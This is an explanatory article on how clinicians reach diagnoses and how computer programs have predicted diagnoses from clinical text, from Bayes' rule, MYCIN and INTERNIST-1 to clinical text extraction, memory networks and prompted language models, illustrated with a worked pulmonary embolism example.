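# Predicting diagnoses from clinical text and modelling diagnostic reasoning

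## What happens when a clinician makes a diagnosis, and where does text come in?

A program that predicts a diagnosis from clinical text takes what clinicians have written about a patient and outputs the name of a disease. Modelling diagnostic reasoning is a larger task, because the program must also represent how the patient's findings, suspected diseases and test results lead to that diagnosis. Both tasks belong to natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Most recent work on them uses language models, which are neural networks that are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

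Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or suggestions about a particular patient. It does not have to involve language. *The Value of Clinical Decision Support in Healthcare* (Schäfer, Lajmi and colleagues, 2025) describes prescription checks, programs that list possible diagnoses, and a warning system at the University of Leipzig that raises more than 6,000 alarms a year.

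### From a complaint to a working diagnosis

Clinicians usually start with the complaint that brought the patient in and basic facts such as age, then ask which diseases could explain the complaint. In *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, Mandell compares this to the scientific method because clinicians form hypotheses and then test them.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department five days after an eleven-hour flight. She has been short of breath since the morning, and the right side of her chest hurts when she breathes in. She has a cough, a slight fever and a heart rate of 104 beats a minute, and she takes oestrogen for menopausal symptoms. Neither leg is swollen or sore, and she has not coughed up blood.

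Pneumonia would explain most of this. So would a pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot, usually from a leg vein, lodges in an artery of the lung. A collapsed lung is also possible, and a strained chest muscle would at least explain the pain. Such a list is called a differential diagnosis, and clinicians draw it up early. According to teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), they list three to five diseases within the first five minutes. In the University of Washington's online teaching text *Clinical Reasoning*, the prioritised list consists of the most likely and the most serious explanations, so embolism stays on this woman's list even if pneumonia is more likely.

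The flight is weaker evidence of a clot than it looks. *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism* (Reyes and Abe, 2026), a chapter of the US government's handbook on travel health, cites two studies of flights longer than four hours, which put the risk of a clot at 1 in 4,656 and 1 in 6,000 per passenger per flight. Most clots that follow a flight appear within one to two weeks, so her timing fits, and most travellers who get one already had another risk factor, as she does with her oestrogen. But because she has chest pain and breathlessness, she should be compared with other patients whom doctors evaluate for embolism, rather than with passengers in general. Fewer than one in ten of those patients has an embolism, according to the current American guideline, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026).

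*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes the work that follows as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it together with what they already have, and settle on a working diagnosis, which may be one disease or a list of possibilities. They then repeat these steps. They can gather information by talking to the patient, examining her, ordering tests, or asking a colleague, in any order, and each answer affects what is worth asking next. If the woman mentions an earlier clot, the clinician will examine her legs more carefully. When the list has shrunk to one or two diseases, the clinician checks whether the leading diagnosis explains all the findings, whether it suits this particular patient, and whether one disease is enough.

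The cycle stops when the clinicians judge that they know enough to act, usually well before they are certain. That judgement depends on how sure they are, how much good and harm treatment could do, and what they would gain or lose by investigating further, including the effects of delay. Teachers of medicine describe this using two thresholds. Tufts Medicine's *Glossary of Key Terms* defines the threshold to test as the probability of a disease above which clinicians should test for it, and the threshold to treat as the probability above which they should treat it. Both are low for pulmonary embolism, because early treatment can do far more good than unnecessary treatment does harm.

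Testing is sometimes riskier than treating without a confirmed diagnosis. The National Academies committee describes a 90-year-old lawyer with a new lung nodule. A biopsy was so risky for him, and cancer so likely, that the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating him without one. A patient's response to a drug can also inform the diagnosis, but it is poor evidence because people recover for other reasons and some don't respond to the right drug.

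### Recognising a pattern and testing a hypothesis

Some diagnoses need hardly any of this. A clinician who sees a bull's-eye rash thinks of Lyme disease at once, without listing alternatives. Psychologists call this fast, largely unconscious matching System 1, and slow, deliberate analysis System 2. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with around 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds, which is far too fast for step-by-step reasoning. At that accuracy, many errors remain for a second look to catch.

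An experienced doctor may think "embolism" as soon as the woman from the flight mentions the journey, or "pneumonia" as soon as she coughs. Deliberate testing goes in the other direction, from each disease to the findings expected in the patient. If she has pneumonia, a chest X-ray will probably show a patch of inflamed lung. If she has an embolism, the X-ray may look normal and one of her legs may be tender. The clinician checks which of these predictions hold and adjusts the list of possible diagnoses. Researchers who study written reasoning classify these steps into types, such as generating hypotheses and evaluating evidence.

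Clinicians use both modes. Fast recognition tends to produce the candidate diagnoses, and clinicians turn to slower analysis when several diseases fit or none does. Novices rely more on analysis because they remember fewer cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. Slowing down would not prevent every mistake, because a doctor who never learned that embolism can cause a fever will not work it out with more time.

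### What a test result does to a probability

Bayes' rule expresses deliberate testing mathematically. It gives the probability of a disease after a test result (the posttest probability) from the probability before it (the pretest probability) and the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

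The usual blood test for suspected embolism measures D-dimer, a fragment left when the body breaks down a clot. Levels rise in almost everyone with an embolism, but *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls* explains that they also rise with infection, pregnancy, injury, cancer and age. The test therefore has many false positives.

Suppose that the woman's doctor puts the pretest probability of embolism at 15%, and that the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. All three figures are illustrative. Among 2,000 patients just like her, 300 would have an embolism and 1,700 would not, and the results would fall out like this:

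| | Embolism | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 285 | 1,020 | 1,305 |
| Test negative | 15 | 680 | 695 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Of the 695 patients with a negative test, 15 have an embolism, which is about 2%. Of the 1,305 with a positive test, 285 have one, or about 22%. Written as a formula, with *p* for the pretest probability, the calculation for a negative result is

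(1 − sensitivity) × *p* ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*)] = 0.0075 ÷ 0.3475 ≈ 0.02

and for a positive result

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)] = 0.1425 ÷ 0.6525 ≈ 0.22.

A positive result raises the probability of embolism only from 15% to 22%. Embolism is still the less likely explanation, but the guideline calls for a scan of the lung arteries because 22% is far too high a chance of such a dangerous disease to leave uninvestigated. A negative result is much more informative, since only 15 in 695 patients who test negative have an embolism. That is almost exactly the 2% of missed cases that Creager and colleagues give as the accepted rate for a strategy that rules out embolism.

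A patient with a pretest probability of 50% would still have an 11% chance of embolism after the same negative result, which is why Creager and colleagues reserve D-dimer for patients below 50% and send those above it straight to a scan. The risk also depends on the test's sensitivity. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* gives a median sensitivity of 99% for one family of laboratory methods, which would lower the woman's risk after a negative test to less than half a percent. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments*, a July 2026 study of 1,316 patients, found a sensitivity of only 87.4%, which would leave her risk at about 5%. That study was retrospective and lacked standardised pretest scores, so the lower figure may partly reflect which patients doctors chose to test.

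Doctors often estimate a pretest probability from their overall impression, and often with a checklist such as the Wells score. The woman gets 1.5 points on it for her fast heartbeat and none for the flight, since the immobility item requires at least three days of immobility or recent surgery. Another item adds three points if the doctor thinks embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. She therefore scores 1.5 ("PE unlikely") if her doctor favours pneumonia and 4.5 ("PE likely") if the doctor favours embolism. The same opinion can change how the doctor reads the blood test. Under the YEARS rule, one of the strategies in the guideline, the cut-off for D-dimer is 1,000 micrograms per litre if the patient has no signs of a leg clot, is not coughing blood and has a likelier diagnosis than embolism. Otherwise it is 500. With a result of 700, she would go home or have a scan depending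 on which diagnosis her doctor favours.

So the arithmetic does not replace judgement, and few clinicians do it formally at the bedside. The teachers at UCSF consider it crucial to master but concede that it only remotely resembles diagnosis in practice. One reason is that somebody has to think of the disease before the arithmetic can begin.

### What clinicians write, and when

Each stage of diagnosis produces text. Within minutes of the woman's arrival, a nurse writes a triage note that records her complaint in a few words, her pulse, temperature and oxygen level, and how urgently she needs a doctor. The nurse may mention the flight but will rarely name a disease.

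If the patient is admitted, a doctor writes an admission note in the first hours. This is the fullest account of her condition before anyone knows the diagnosis. It covers the history of the present illness, earlier illnesses, family and social history, medicines, the physical examination and the first test results. It normally ends with an assessment, which sets out the differential diagnosis, and a plan for tests and treatment. Much of the reasoning that doctors write down is in these last paragraphs.

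Progress notes follow, usually daily. They record what has changed, which results have come back and how the team now sees the case, so reading them in order shows how the team's confidence in a diagnosis rises or falls. Doctors often copy text from one day's note into the next, so a suspected diagnosis can remain in the notes after the team has abandoned it. Nurses, physiotherapists and radiologists add their own entries, which sometimes contain the decisive clue.

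Clinicians write the discharge summary last, when they already know the outcome of the stay. They describe the stay with that knowledge, record the final diagnosis, treatment and follow-up arrangements, and tend to leave out findings that suggested other diagnoses. This is convenient for the next doctor, but if the summary names the diagnosis, a program that is supposed to predict it can find the answer in the text. This problem is known as label leakage.

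Hospitals also assign billing codes to each stay, using the International Classification of Diseases, a catalogue with a short code for every recognised condition. Trained coders usually do this from the notes after discharge, and the codes go to insurers and into health statistics. Researchers like them because they are plentiful and easy to count, but a code is not a confirmed diagnosis. A code for an embolism shows that somebody documented one in a way the billing rules accept, even if no scan has shown the clot. Under the rules in the United States, a hospital codes a "probable" embolism at discharge as if it were established, whereas an outpatient clinic must code the symptoms instead. A single stay can also produce many codes. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a Swiss study by Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), the median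 was 13 codes even among patients whose diagnosis had gone smoothly.

Even the doctors' own final diagnosis is an imperfect standard. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, another Swiss study from 2026, compared the emergency department's assessment with the diagnosis at discharge. The researchers call a mismatch a discrepancy rather than an error, because error is much harder to establish. An early diagnosis can be reasonable given the evidence available in the first hour and still turn out to be wrong.

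### How often diagnosis goes wrong

Marx and colleagues tried to count diagnostic errors, which they defined as missed opportunities to make a correct and timely diagnosis. Two experienced internists read the records of 347 randomly ordered patients from five hospitals. To limit the influence of hindsight, they read each record in chronological order, starting with what the treating doctors knew at admission. They found at least one error in 52 patients (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%), and in 43 of these patients the error caused some harm.

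The figure depends on the method. A recent American study with similar methods found 7%, and Marx and colleagues suggest that their broader definition explains part of the gap. The two reviewers, both trained doctors, also disagreed at first about 48 patients after reading the same records. After discussion, they placed 32 of these patients in the error group, and these made up well over half of the errors in the final count.

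The final diagnosis was seldom the only thing that had gone wrong. In 40 of the 52 patients, somebody had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all, and in 31 a necessary test was done late or never. One patient had stopped taking a blood thinner before a bowel procedure and three days later felt a sharp pain on breathing in. The team suspected pneumonia. The chest X-ray showed no sign of it, and they decided to observe. Later that day the patient fainted, and a scan found clots in both lungs. In another case the doctors made the opposite mistake, blaming a patient's collapse on a suspected embolism while a destructive infection spread through the leg.

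Marx and colleagues could reconstruct such sequences only from what was in the notes. A contributing factor counted only if somebody had documented it. If a doctor suspected something and then ruled it out without writing it down, the reviewers had no way to know, and neither would a program reading the same record.

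## How have computer programs turned clinical text into a diagnosis?

For their first decades, diagnostic programs did not read clinical notes. A doctor had to describe the patient in terms the program could process, and researchers concentrated on how the program got from that description to a diagnosis.

The theory came before the programs. Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959), an article in *Science*, used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to describe how doctors reason. Suppose the woman from the flight could only have pneumonia or an embolism. There are four combinations: neither, only pneumonia, only an embolism, or both. Logic rules out any combination that contradicts medical knowledge, including "neither" if one of the two diseases must be causing her chest pain. Bayes' rule then gives a probability to each of the three remaining combinations.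 Value theory helps the doctor choose a treatment by weighing how good or bad each possible outcome would be for her. But each additional disease doubles the number of combinations, so ten diseases give 1,024, and internal medicine has hundreds of diseases.

*Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a later commentary, ranks the article above everything else published on the subject before 1960. It also points out that the computers of the time ran jobs in batches, so a program could not ask a doctor one question and use the answer to choose the next. Early researchers therefore usually tried to reach a diagnosis from the whole medical record at once.

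Bayes' rule has stayed in use longer than those machines. *A Cross-Sectional Study on Whether Comprehensively Gathering Information From Medical Records Is Useful for the Collection of Operational Characteristics* (2024) calls it a classic and powerful clinical tool that researchers often choose because it resembles how clinicians reason.

### Expert systems and their typed questions

By the 1970s a doctor could use a terminal to exchange questions and answers with a program. A team at Stanford University built one such program, MYCIN, to advise on bacterial infections and antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that combines a store of specialist knowledge with a separate procedure for drawing inferences from it.

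MYCIN's knowledge took the form of about 500 rules. Under one rule, which van Melle reproduces in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that an organism is *Bacteroides* if it is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).

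MYCIN multiplied the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the laboratory was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about oxygen, the rule would give *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second rule that supported *Bacteroides* with 0.5 would close half of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. These numbers express the judgement of the specialists who wrote the rules, not probabilities measured in patients.

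MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that could conclude something about identity and checked the rule's conditions. If a fact was missing, finding it became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that could establish it. When the rules could not supply the answer, the program prompted the doctor for it. In one sample consultation, about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, the doctor answered some 50 questions before MYCIN listed four candidate organisms and recommended the antibiotic gentamicin. The doctor could also show how certain an answer was. For example, "GI (6)" meant that the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, with a certainty of 6 out of 10.

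Doctors could also type WHY in reply to a question. When MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase to a culture, WHY displayed the rule the program was trying to apply, which would help decide whether the organism was a contaminant. A second WHY showed the rule that depended on whether it was a contaminant, and a third went one goal higher. Typing HOW listed the rules the program had used to reach an earlier conclusion. MYCIN produced these explanations from the same rules that it executed, so they showed the inference it had actually made.

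Having doctors type everything into MYCIN was a compromise. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that the team first planned a program to monitor antibiotic prescriptions using data from three Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. Linking the three was difficult, so the team built a program that questioned doctors directly. MYCIN, which never entered routine use, could match keywords in a doctor's short typed questions but could not read a clinical note.

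INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, attempted to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings, which took 15 person-years to build. Each profile lists the findings that can occur in a disease, with two numbers for each. The evoking strength is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency is how often patients with the disease have it. Every finding also has an import, which is how important it is to explain that finding in any patient.

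The program turned these ratings into points:

| Rating | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

For example, a patient might have jaundice, a slightly enlarged liver and spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, but no fever. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, the three findings have evoking strengths of 1, 1 and 2, so the disease gets 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 points. It loses 15 points because most people with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever (frequency 4). A finding of import 3 that is not in the profile would lower the total to −7. Alcoholic hepatitis could still rank first, because only the difference between its score and those of its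 competitors counted.

INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them explained alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. The program accepted the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points a disease received for a finding that occurs in no other disease. Until then, it chose its questions based on the scores. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings common in those diseases, since their absence would count heavily against a disease. If two to four were that close, it looked for questions that would distinguish them. If the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked for evidence that would confirm the leader.

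*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) shows how the program's list of possible diagnoses changed during one session. The user typed in 25 facts about a man with fever, jaundice, failing kidneys, a history of alcoholism and exposure to small mammals. INTERNIST-1 began with five liver diseases. It asked about four kinds of abdominal pain, and the four negative answers lowered the scores of all five. Leptospirosis, an infection that people catch from animals, then ranked first, with sarcoidosis as its only competitor. Shaking chills widened the lead, and a positive antibody test confirmed leptospirosis. The program then removed the findings that leptospirosis explained and worked on the rest, starting with the liver and moving on to the kidneys. It asked at least twenty more questions about the kidneys without reaching a conclusion.

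Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses, established by pathologists or by general agreement. The program got 25 right, including those where it ranked the correct disease first but did not settle on it. The hospital's clinicians got 28 right, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal got 35. The comparison favoured the program, because the team had left out 23 of that year's first 42 cases, each of which had at least one major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base. These results are more than forty years old and only of historical interest, but the errors are still instructive.

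The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case INTERNIST-1 concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease profiles did not distinguish what leads to a disease from what results from it. The program also had no representation of time and could not withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it. Another fault was that it counted related findings twice. Bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, usually appears in the urine when a certain form of it is high in the blood, yet the program gave separate points for each finding.

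Before INTERNIST-1 could start on a diagnosis, a user had to enter the patient's findings in the program's own vocabulary. For the woman from the flight, the entries would include AGE GTR THAN 55, DYSPNEA ABRUPT ONSET and CHEST PAIN LATERAL EXACERBATION WITH BREATHING. A doctor who had already written an admission note would have to record the same findings again.

### Extracting findings from a note

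Natural language processing offered a way to take findings directly from the clinical note. Demner-Fushman, Chapman and McDonald review the attempts in *What can natural language processing do for clinical decision support?* (2009). After an inventive early period, most researchers turned to other biomedical text, while a few large medical centres continued to work on clinical notes. By 2009, wider interest in the notes had only recently revived. *Extracting Information from Textual Documents in the Electronic Health Record* (2008) explains that an extraction program returns facts, whereas a search engine returns documents.

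Suppose the woman's admission note contains this sentence: "Sudden SOB and pleuritic chest pain, denies haemoptysis or leg swelling, mother had PE." The program first splits the sentence into words and marks the words and phrases that name something medical, a step called named entity recognition. Older programs look the words up in dictionaries, and newer ones learn from sentences in which people have marked the medical terms.

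Next, the program maps each term to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "SOB", "short of breath" and "dyspnoea" are treated as one finding. MetaMap, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, links text to the Metathesaurus, a very large collection of medical concepts in which all three expressions share one code (Aronson and Lang, *An overview of MetaMap*, 2010). Abbreviations are harder to map because they can have more than one meaning. "PE" stands for pulmonary embolism here, but at the top of another paragraph it usually means physical examination, so the program has to use the surrounding words to choose between them.

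The program must then work out what the sentence says about each concept. A simple method looks for trigger words such as "no" and "denies" and marks the terms that follow as absent. The difficulty is knowing where to stop. In this sentence "denies" applies to both the haemoptysis (coughing up blood) and the leg swelling, but a rule that runs on to the full stop would also cancel the mother's embolism. A program that ignores the word "mother" makes a different mistake, because it records an embolism in the patient. Correct output would look like this:

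| Words in the note | Concept | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SOB | Shortness of breath | Present |
| pleuritic chest pain | Chest pain on breathing | Present |
| haemoptysis | Coughing up blood | Absent |
| leg swelling | Leg swelling | Absent |
| PE | Pulmonary embolism | Present in the patient's mother |

Hospitals still use programs of this kind. Kocaman, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential*, ran one on 138,250 notes and reports from 5,000 patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A clinical expert checked samples of the output and found that 98.9% of the terms labelled as procedures were correct, compared with 92.9% of the symptoms, 91.8% of the diseases and 82.1% of the drugs. The expert looked only at terms the program had found, so the study did not measure how many it missed. Several of the researchers work at John Snow Labs, which makes the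 software.

The program was less reliable at deciding whether a finding was present or absent, getting 88.9% of 342 sentences right. If such errors were independent, it would get the status of all four of the woman's own findings right in about 62% of cases. A mistake about whether even one finding, such as coughing up blood, is present can move a disease up or down the list.

The type of note also matters. Demner-Fushman and colleagues discuss the distinct "sublanguages" of medicine, which the Mount Sinai figures illustrate. Sentences averaged 36 words and symbols in progress notes, mainly because some were extremely long, and about 12 in radiology and pathology reports. Kocaman and colleagues therefore recommend a separate set-up for each type of note.

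Turning extracted information into a diagnosis takes a further step, such as INTERNIST-1's scoring system, a calculation with Bayes' rule, or a classifier, which is a program that learns from examples to assign cases to categories. At Mount Sinai, classifiers used the extracted terms to estimate the risk of metastatic cancer and of aggressive episodes in psychiatric patients. The study does not report how well the classifiers worked.

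### Learning diagnoses from labelled notes

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples instead of following handwritten rules. Researchers collect thousands of notes, each labelled with the diagnoses that doctors recorded for the patient, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until its output matches those labels as closely as possible.

A patient can have several diseases, so predicting diagnoses is usually a multi-label task. One note used in *Condensed Memory Networks for Clinical Diagnostic Inferencing* (Prakash, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a 76-year-old man who had very low blood pressure and had passed no urine for 17 hours. To be correct, a program would have to give all three of his recorded diagnoses, which were cardiorespiratory arrest, a type of heart attack and acute renal failure.

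The program first converts the note into a vector, which is a list of numbers. From this vector it computes a score *z* for every diagnosis on a fixed list, and a sigmoid function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid function converts a score of 0 to 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88 and a score of −2 to 0.12. Each diagnosis has its own sigmoid, so several outputs can be close to 1 at once. The common alternative, softmax, makes the outputs add up to 1. That suits a task with one correct answer, but here a higher score for the man's kidney failure would lower the output for his heart attack.

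During training, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels. With *y* = 1 for a recorded diagnosis and *y* = 0 for any other, the usual choice is cross-entropy, added up over all the diagnoses on the list:

loss = −Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the program gives the man scores of 0.6 for cardiorespiratory arrest, 0.3 for the heart attack, 0.9 for renal failure and 0.2 for pneumonia, which he did not have. The four parts of the loss are 0.51, 1.20, 0.11 and 0.22, for a total of 2.04. More than half comes from the heart attack. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, so training on this note will mainly raise the heart attack score for similar notes.

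The formula contains nothing about why the man had a heart attack. A word that happens to appear with a diagnosis in the training notes lowers the loss just as well as a symptom of the disease does.

### A network that consults Wikipedia

Prakash and colleagues used notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They chose discharge summaries because these contain the final diagnoses, took the labels from the diagnosis section, and deleted every mention of the label names from the rest of the text. This removes the most obvious label leakage, but not subtler hints.

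The summaries contained 4,186 different diagnoses, many of which appeared in only one note. A program cannot learn much from one example, so the researchers kept only the 50 or 100 most common diagnoses. These covered 97% and 99.97% of the notes, respectively, but the program could never diagnose any of the other 4,000 or so diseases. Similarly, INTERNIST-1 could not diagnose a disease if nobody had written a profile for it.

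To give the network medical knowledge from outside the notes, the researchers searched Wikipedia for each diagnosis and kept the opening paragraph and the section on signs and symptoms. These texts formed the memory of a memory network, a neural network that compares its input with stored items several times before it answers. In each item, the page text is the key, because its wording resembles a clinical note, and the page title is the value, because it resembles a diagnosis.

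The network cuts the note to 600 words and converts each word into a vector of 500 numbers. It adds these vectors to obtain a starting state *u*₁. Adding discards word order, so "fever, no cough" and "cough, no fever" produce the same sum. The network therefore loses the distinction between present and absent findings, which extraction programs are designed to preserve.

Each pass through the memory is a "hop". In hop *k*, a small neural network compares the current state with the Wikipedia texts and gives each item *i* a weight *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The memory then returns a weighted sum of the title vectors *c*ᵢ, which the network adds to its state:

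*o*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

*u*ₖ₊₁ = *u*ₖ + *o*ₖ

If the note mentions breathlessness and chest pain, the pages on embolism and pneumonia might both get high weights in the first hop. The new state would then contain information from both titles, and this would affect which pages match in the second hop.

Ordinary memory networks make their prediction from the final state, in which the results of earlier hops have become mixed together. Prakash and colleagues added a second, condensed state *ũ*, which retains a compressed version of what came before:

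*ũ*ₖ₊₁ = *u*ₖ₊₁ ⊕ *Dũ*ₖ

The symbol ⊕ joins two vectors end to end, and *D* is a set of learned weights that halves the length of the older one. According to its description, the network halves the newer vector too, so the condensed state does not grow. After the last hop, the network computes its sigmoid outputs from this state. A simpler version, the averaged memory network, carries earlier hops forward in a weighted sum and needs no additional weights.

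The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the notes, used 10% to adjust the design and kept 10% for a single final test. With five hops, the test gave these results:

| Network | Macro AUC, 50 labels | Macro AUC, 100 labels | Precision at five, 50 labels | Precision at five, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Key-value memory network | 0.775 | 0.697 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
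| Averaged memory network | 0.804 | 0.720 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Condensed memory network | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

For one diagnosis, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen note with that diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen note without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Macro AUC is the average of the AUCs for all diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. Precision at five is the share of the network's top five suggestions that are correct. Most notes had fewer than five labels, so even a perfect program would score below 1. For the man with three diagnoses, the maximum is 0.6.

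The condensed network did best on both measures, and more hops helped. With three hops, its macro AUC was only 0.785 for 50 labels and 0.697 for 100. Part of its advantage may come from having 30% more weights than a standard memory network. But the averaged network, which has no additional weights, also beat the two standard designs at five hops, so keeping the earlier hops probably helped too.

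Hamming loss, a third measure, is the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. The condensed network's was 0.01 for 50 labels and 0.05 for 100. These low values make the network look better than it is, because a patient does not have most diseases and so most of the decisions are easy. A program that never predicted any diagnosis would score 0.04 on a note with four of the 100 diagnoses.

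Prakash and colleagues compared their design only with other memory networks, leaving out the standard text classifiers of the time because those could not use an external memory. They also reported no results for a version without Wikipedia, so we cannot tell whether using Wikipedia improved the predictions. The scores are now of historical interest, but the design raises a question that also applies to later systems.

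The researchers never compared a hop, which is one pass through the medical reference, with a step of clinical reasoning, such as proposing a disease or weighing a finding against it. The apparent resemblance between repeated hops and a doctor reconsidering a case is therefore untested. In the diagnostic cycle, a clinician returns to the case with a new answer or test result, whereas every hop starts from the same note and consults the same pages. Training rewarded the network for selecting the right memory items as well as the right labels, but this was only a second way of encouraging it to find the correct disease.

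### Pretrained models and prompted models

The condensed network had to learn its medical language almost entirely from the labelled notes and the Wikipedia extracts. Pretraining removes this limit. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text without diagnosis labels, typically by having it predict hidden words or the continuation of a passage. To complete "the X-ray showed consolidation, consistent with...", a model needs weights that connect consolidation with pneumonia. The training text for a clinical language model includes hospital notes or medical articles, so it also covers the abbreviations and clipped sentences that doctors use.

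Researchers can then add a layer with one sigmoid per diagnosis and continue training on labelled notes, a step known as fine-tuning. The labels and the loss can stay the same, but the representation of the note changes. A pretrained model computes a vector for each word from the words around it, so "PE" in "mother had PE" gets a different vector from "PE" as the heading of a physical examination, and "no" can affect "cough" without affecting "fever". Pretraining also means the model can learn a diagnosis from fewer labelled examples. Early models of this type, from the late 2010s, could process only about 512 words or word fragments at a time, so researchers had to shorten or split long notes. Current models can process far longer records.

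*Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses*, a systematic review from 2023, found that researchers still widely used dictionaries and handwritten patterns, even though deep learning gave excellent results on most tasks. Existing tools such as MetaMap are easy to use and often good enough. Kocaman and colleagues combined older and newer methods, using pretrained models to recognise terms and separate classifiers to estimate risk. They ran the extraction on ordinary processors, partly because many hospitals prefer to keep confidential records on their own machines, which often lack powerful graphics processors.

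A general language model needs neither the extraction step nor the list of labels. The user gives it the note and an instruction, or prompt, such as "List the five most likely diagnoses and the findings for and against each." The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers usually train such models further to follow instructions, and many newer models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model needs no training on labelled notes from the hospital, and it can name a disease that appears only once in MIMIC-III. Researchers now test general models on published hospital cases much like those Miller and colleagues gave to INTERNIST-1.

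Free text is harder to score than a set of sigmoid outputs, one per diagnosis. One answer may say "PE", another "pulmonary thromboembolism" and a third "a clot in the lung", and someone has to decide whether each matches the recorded label. If the user asks how likely the embolism is, the model can write "70%", but it generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the diagnoses it rates at 70% may not be correct 70% of the time.

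When a doctor typed HOW, MYCIN retrieved the rules it had applied. A language model instead generates its reasons as more text. After answering "pulmonary embolism", it can list the flight, the oestrogen and the fast heartbeat in support, but the list may leave out whatever in the note actually led to the answer.

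## How does predicting a diagnosis differ from modelling the reasoning behind it?

Diagnosis prediction means producing a disease label from patient data. A program computes *ŷ* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the patient's record and *ŷ* is the predicted disease. Researchers score the program only by comparing *ŷ* with the recorded label *y*. The statistician Leo Breiman described this approach in a passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022). He treated nature as a black box that turns *x* into *y*, and the researcher's task was to find an *f*(*x*) that predicts *y* well in future cases. The function *f* could be a points system, a memory network or a language model.

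A model of diagnostic reasoning also represents what happens between the record and the label. After each new piece of information it has a state *s*ₜ, made up of the current hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the next test. A new finding changes the state, and the diagnosis comes from the last one:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*ₜ, new finding)

*ŷ* = *h*(*s*_final)

For the woman from the flight, with the illustrative 15% chance of embolism used earlier, the states might look like this:

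| Latest information | Hypotheses | Evidence about embolism | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | Pneumonia most likely, embolism 15% | Oestrogen, fast heartbeat and pain on breathing in count for it; cough and fever suit pneumonia better | D-dimer test |
| Positive D-dimer | Pneumonia still more likely, embolism 22% | Weak support, because infection also raises D-dimer | Scan of the lung arteries |
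| Clot on the scan | Embolism | Direct evidence | Treatment |

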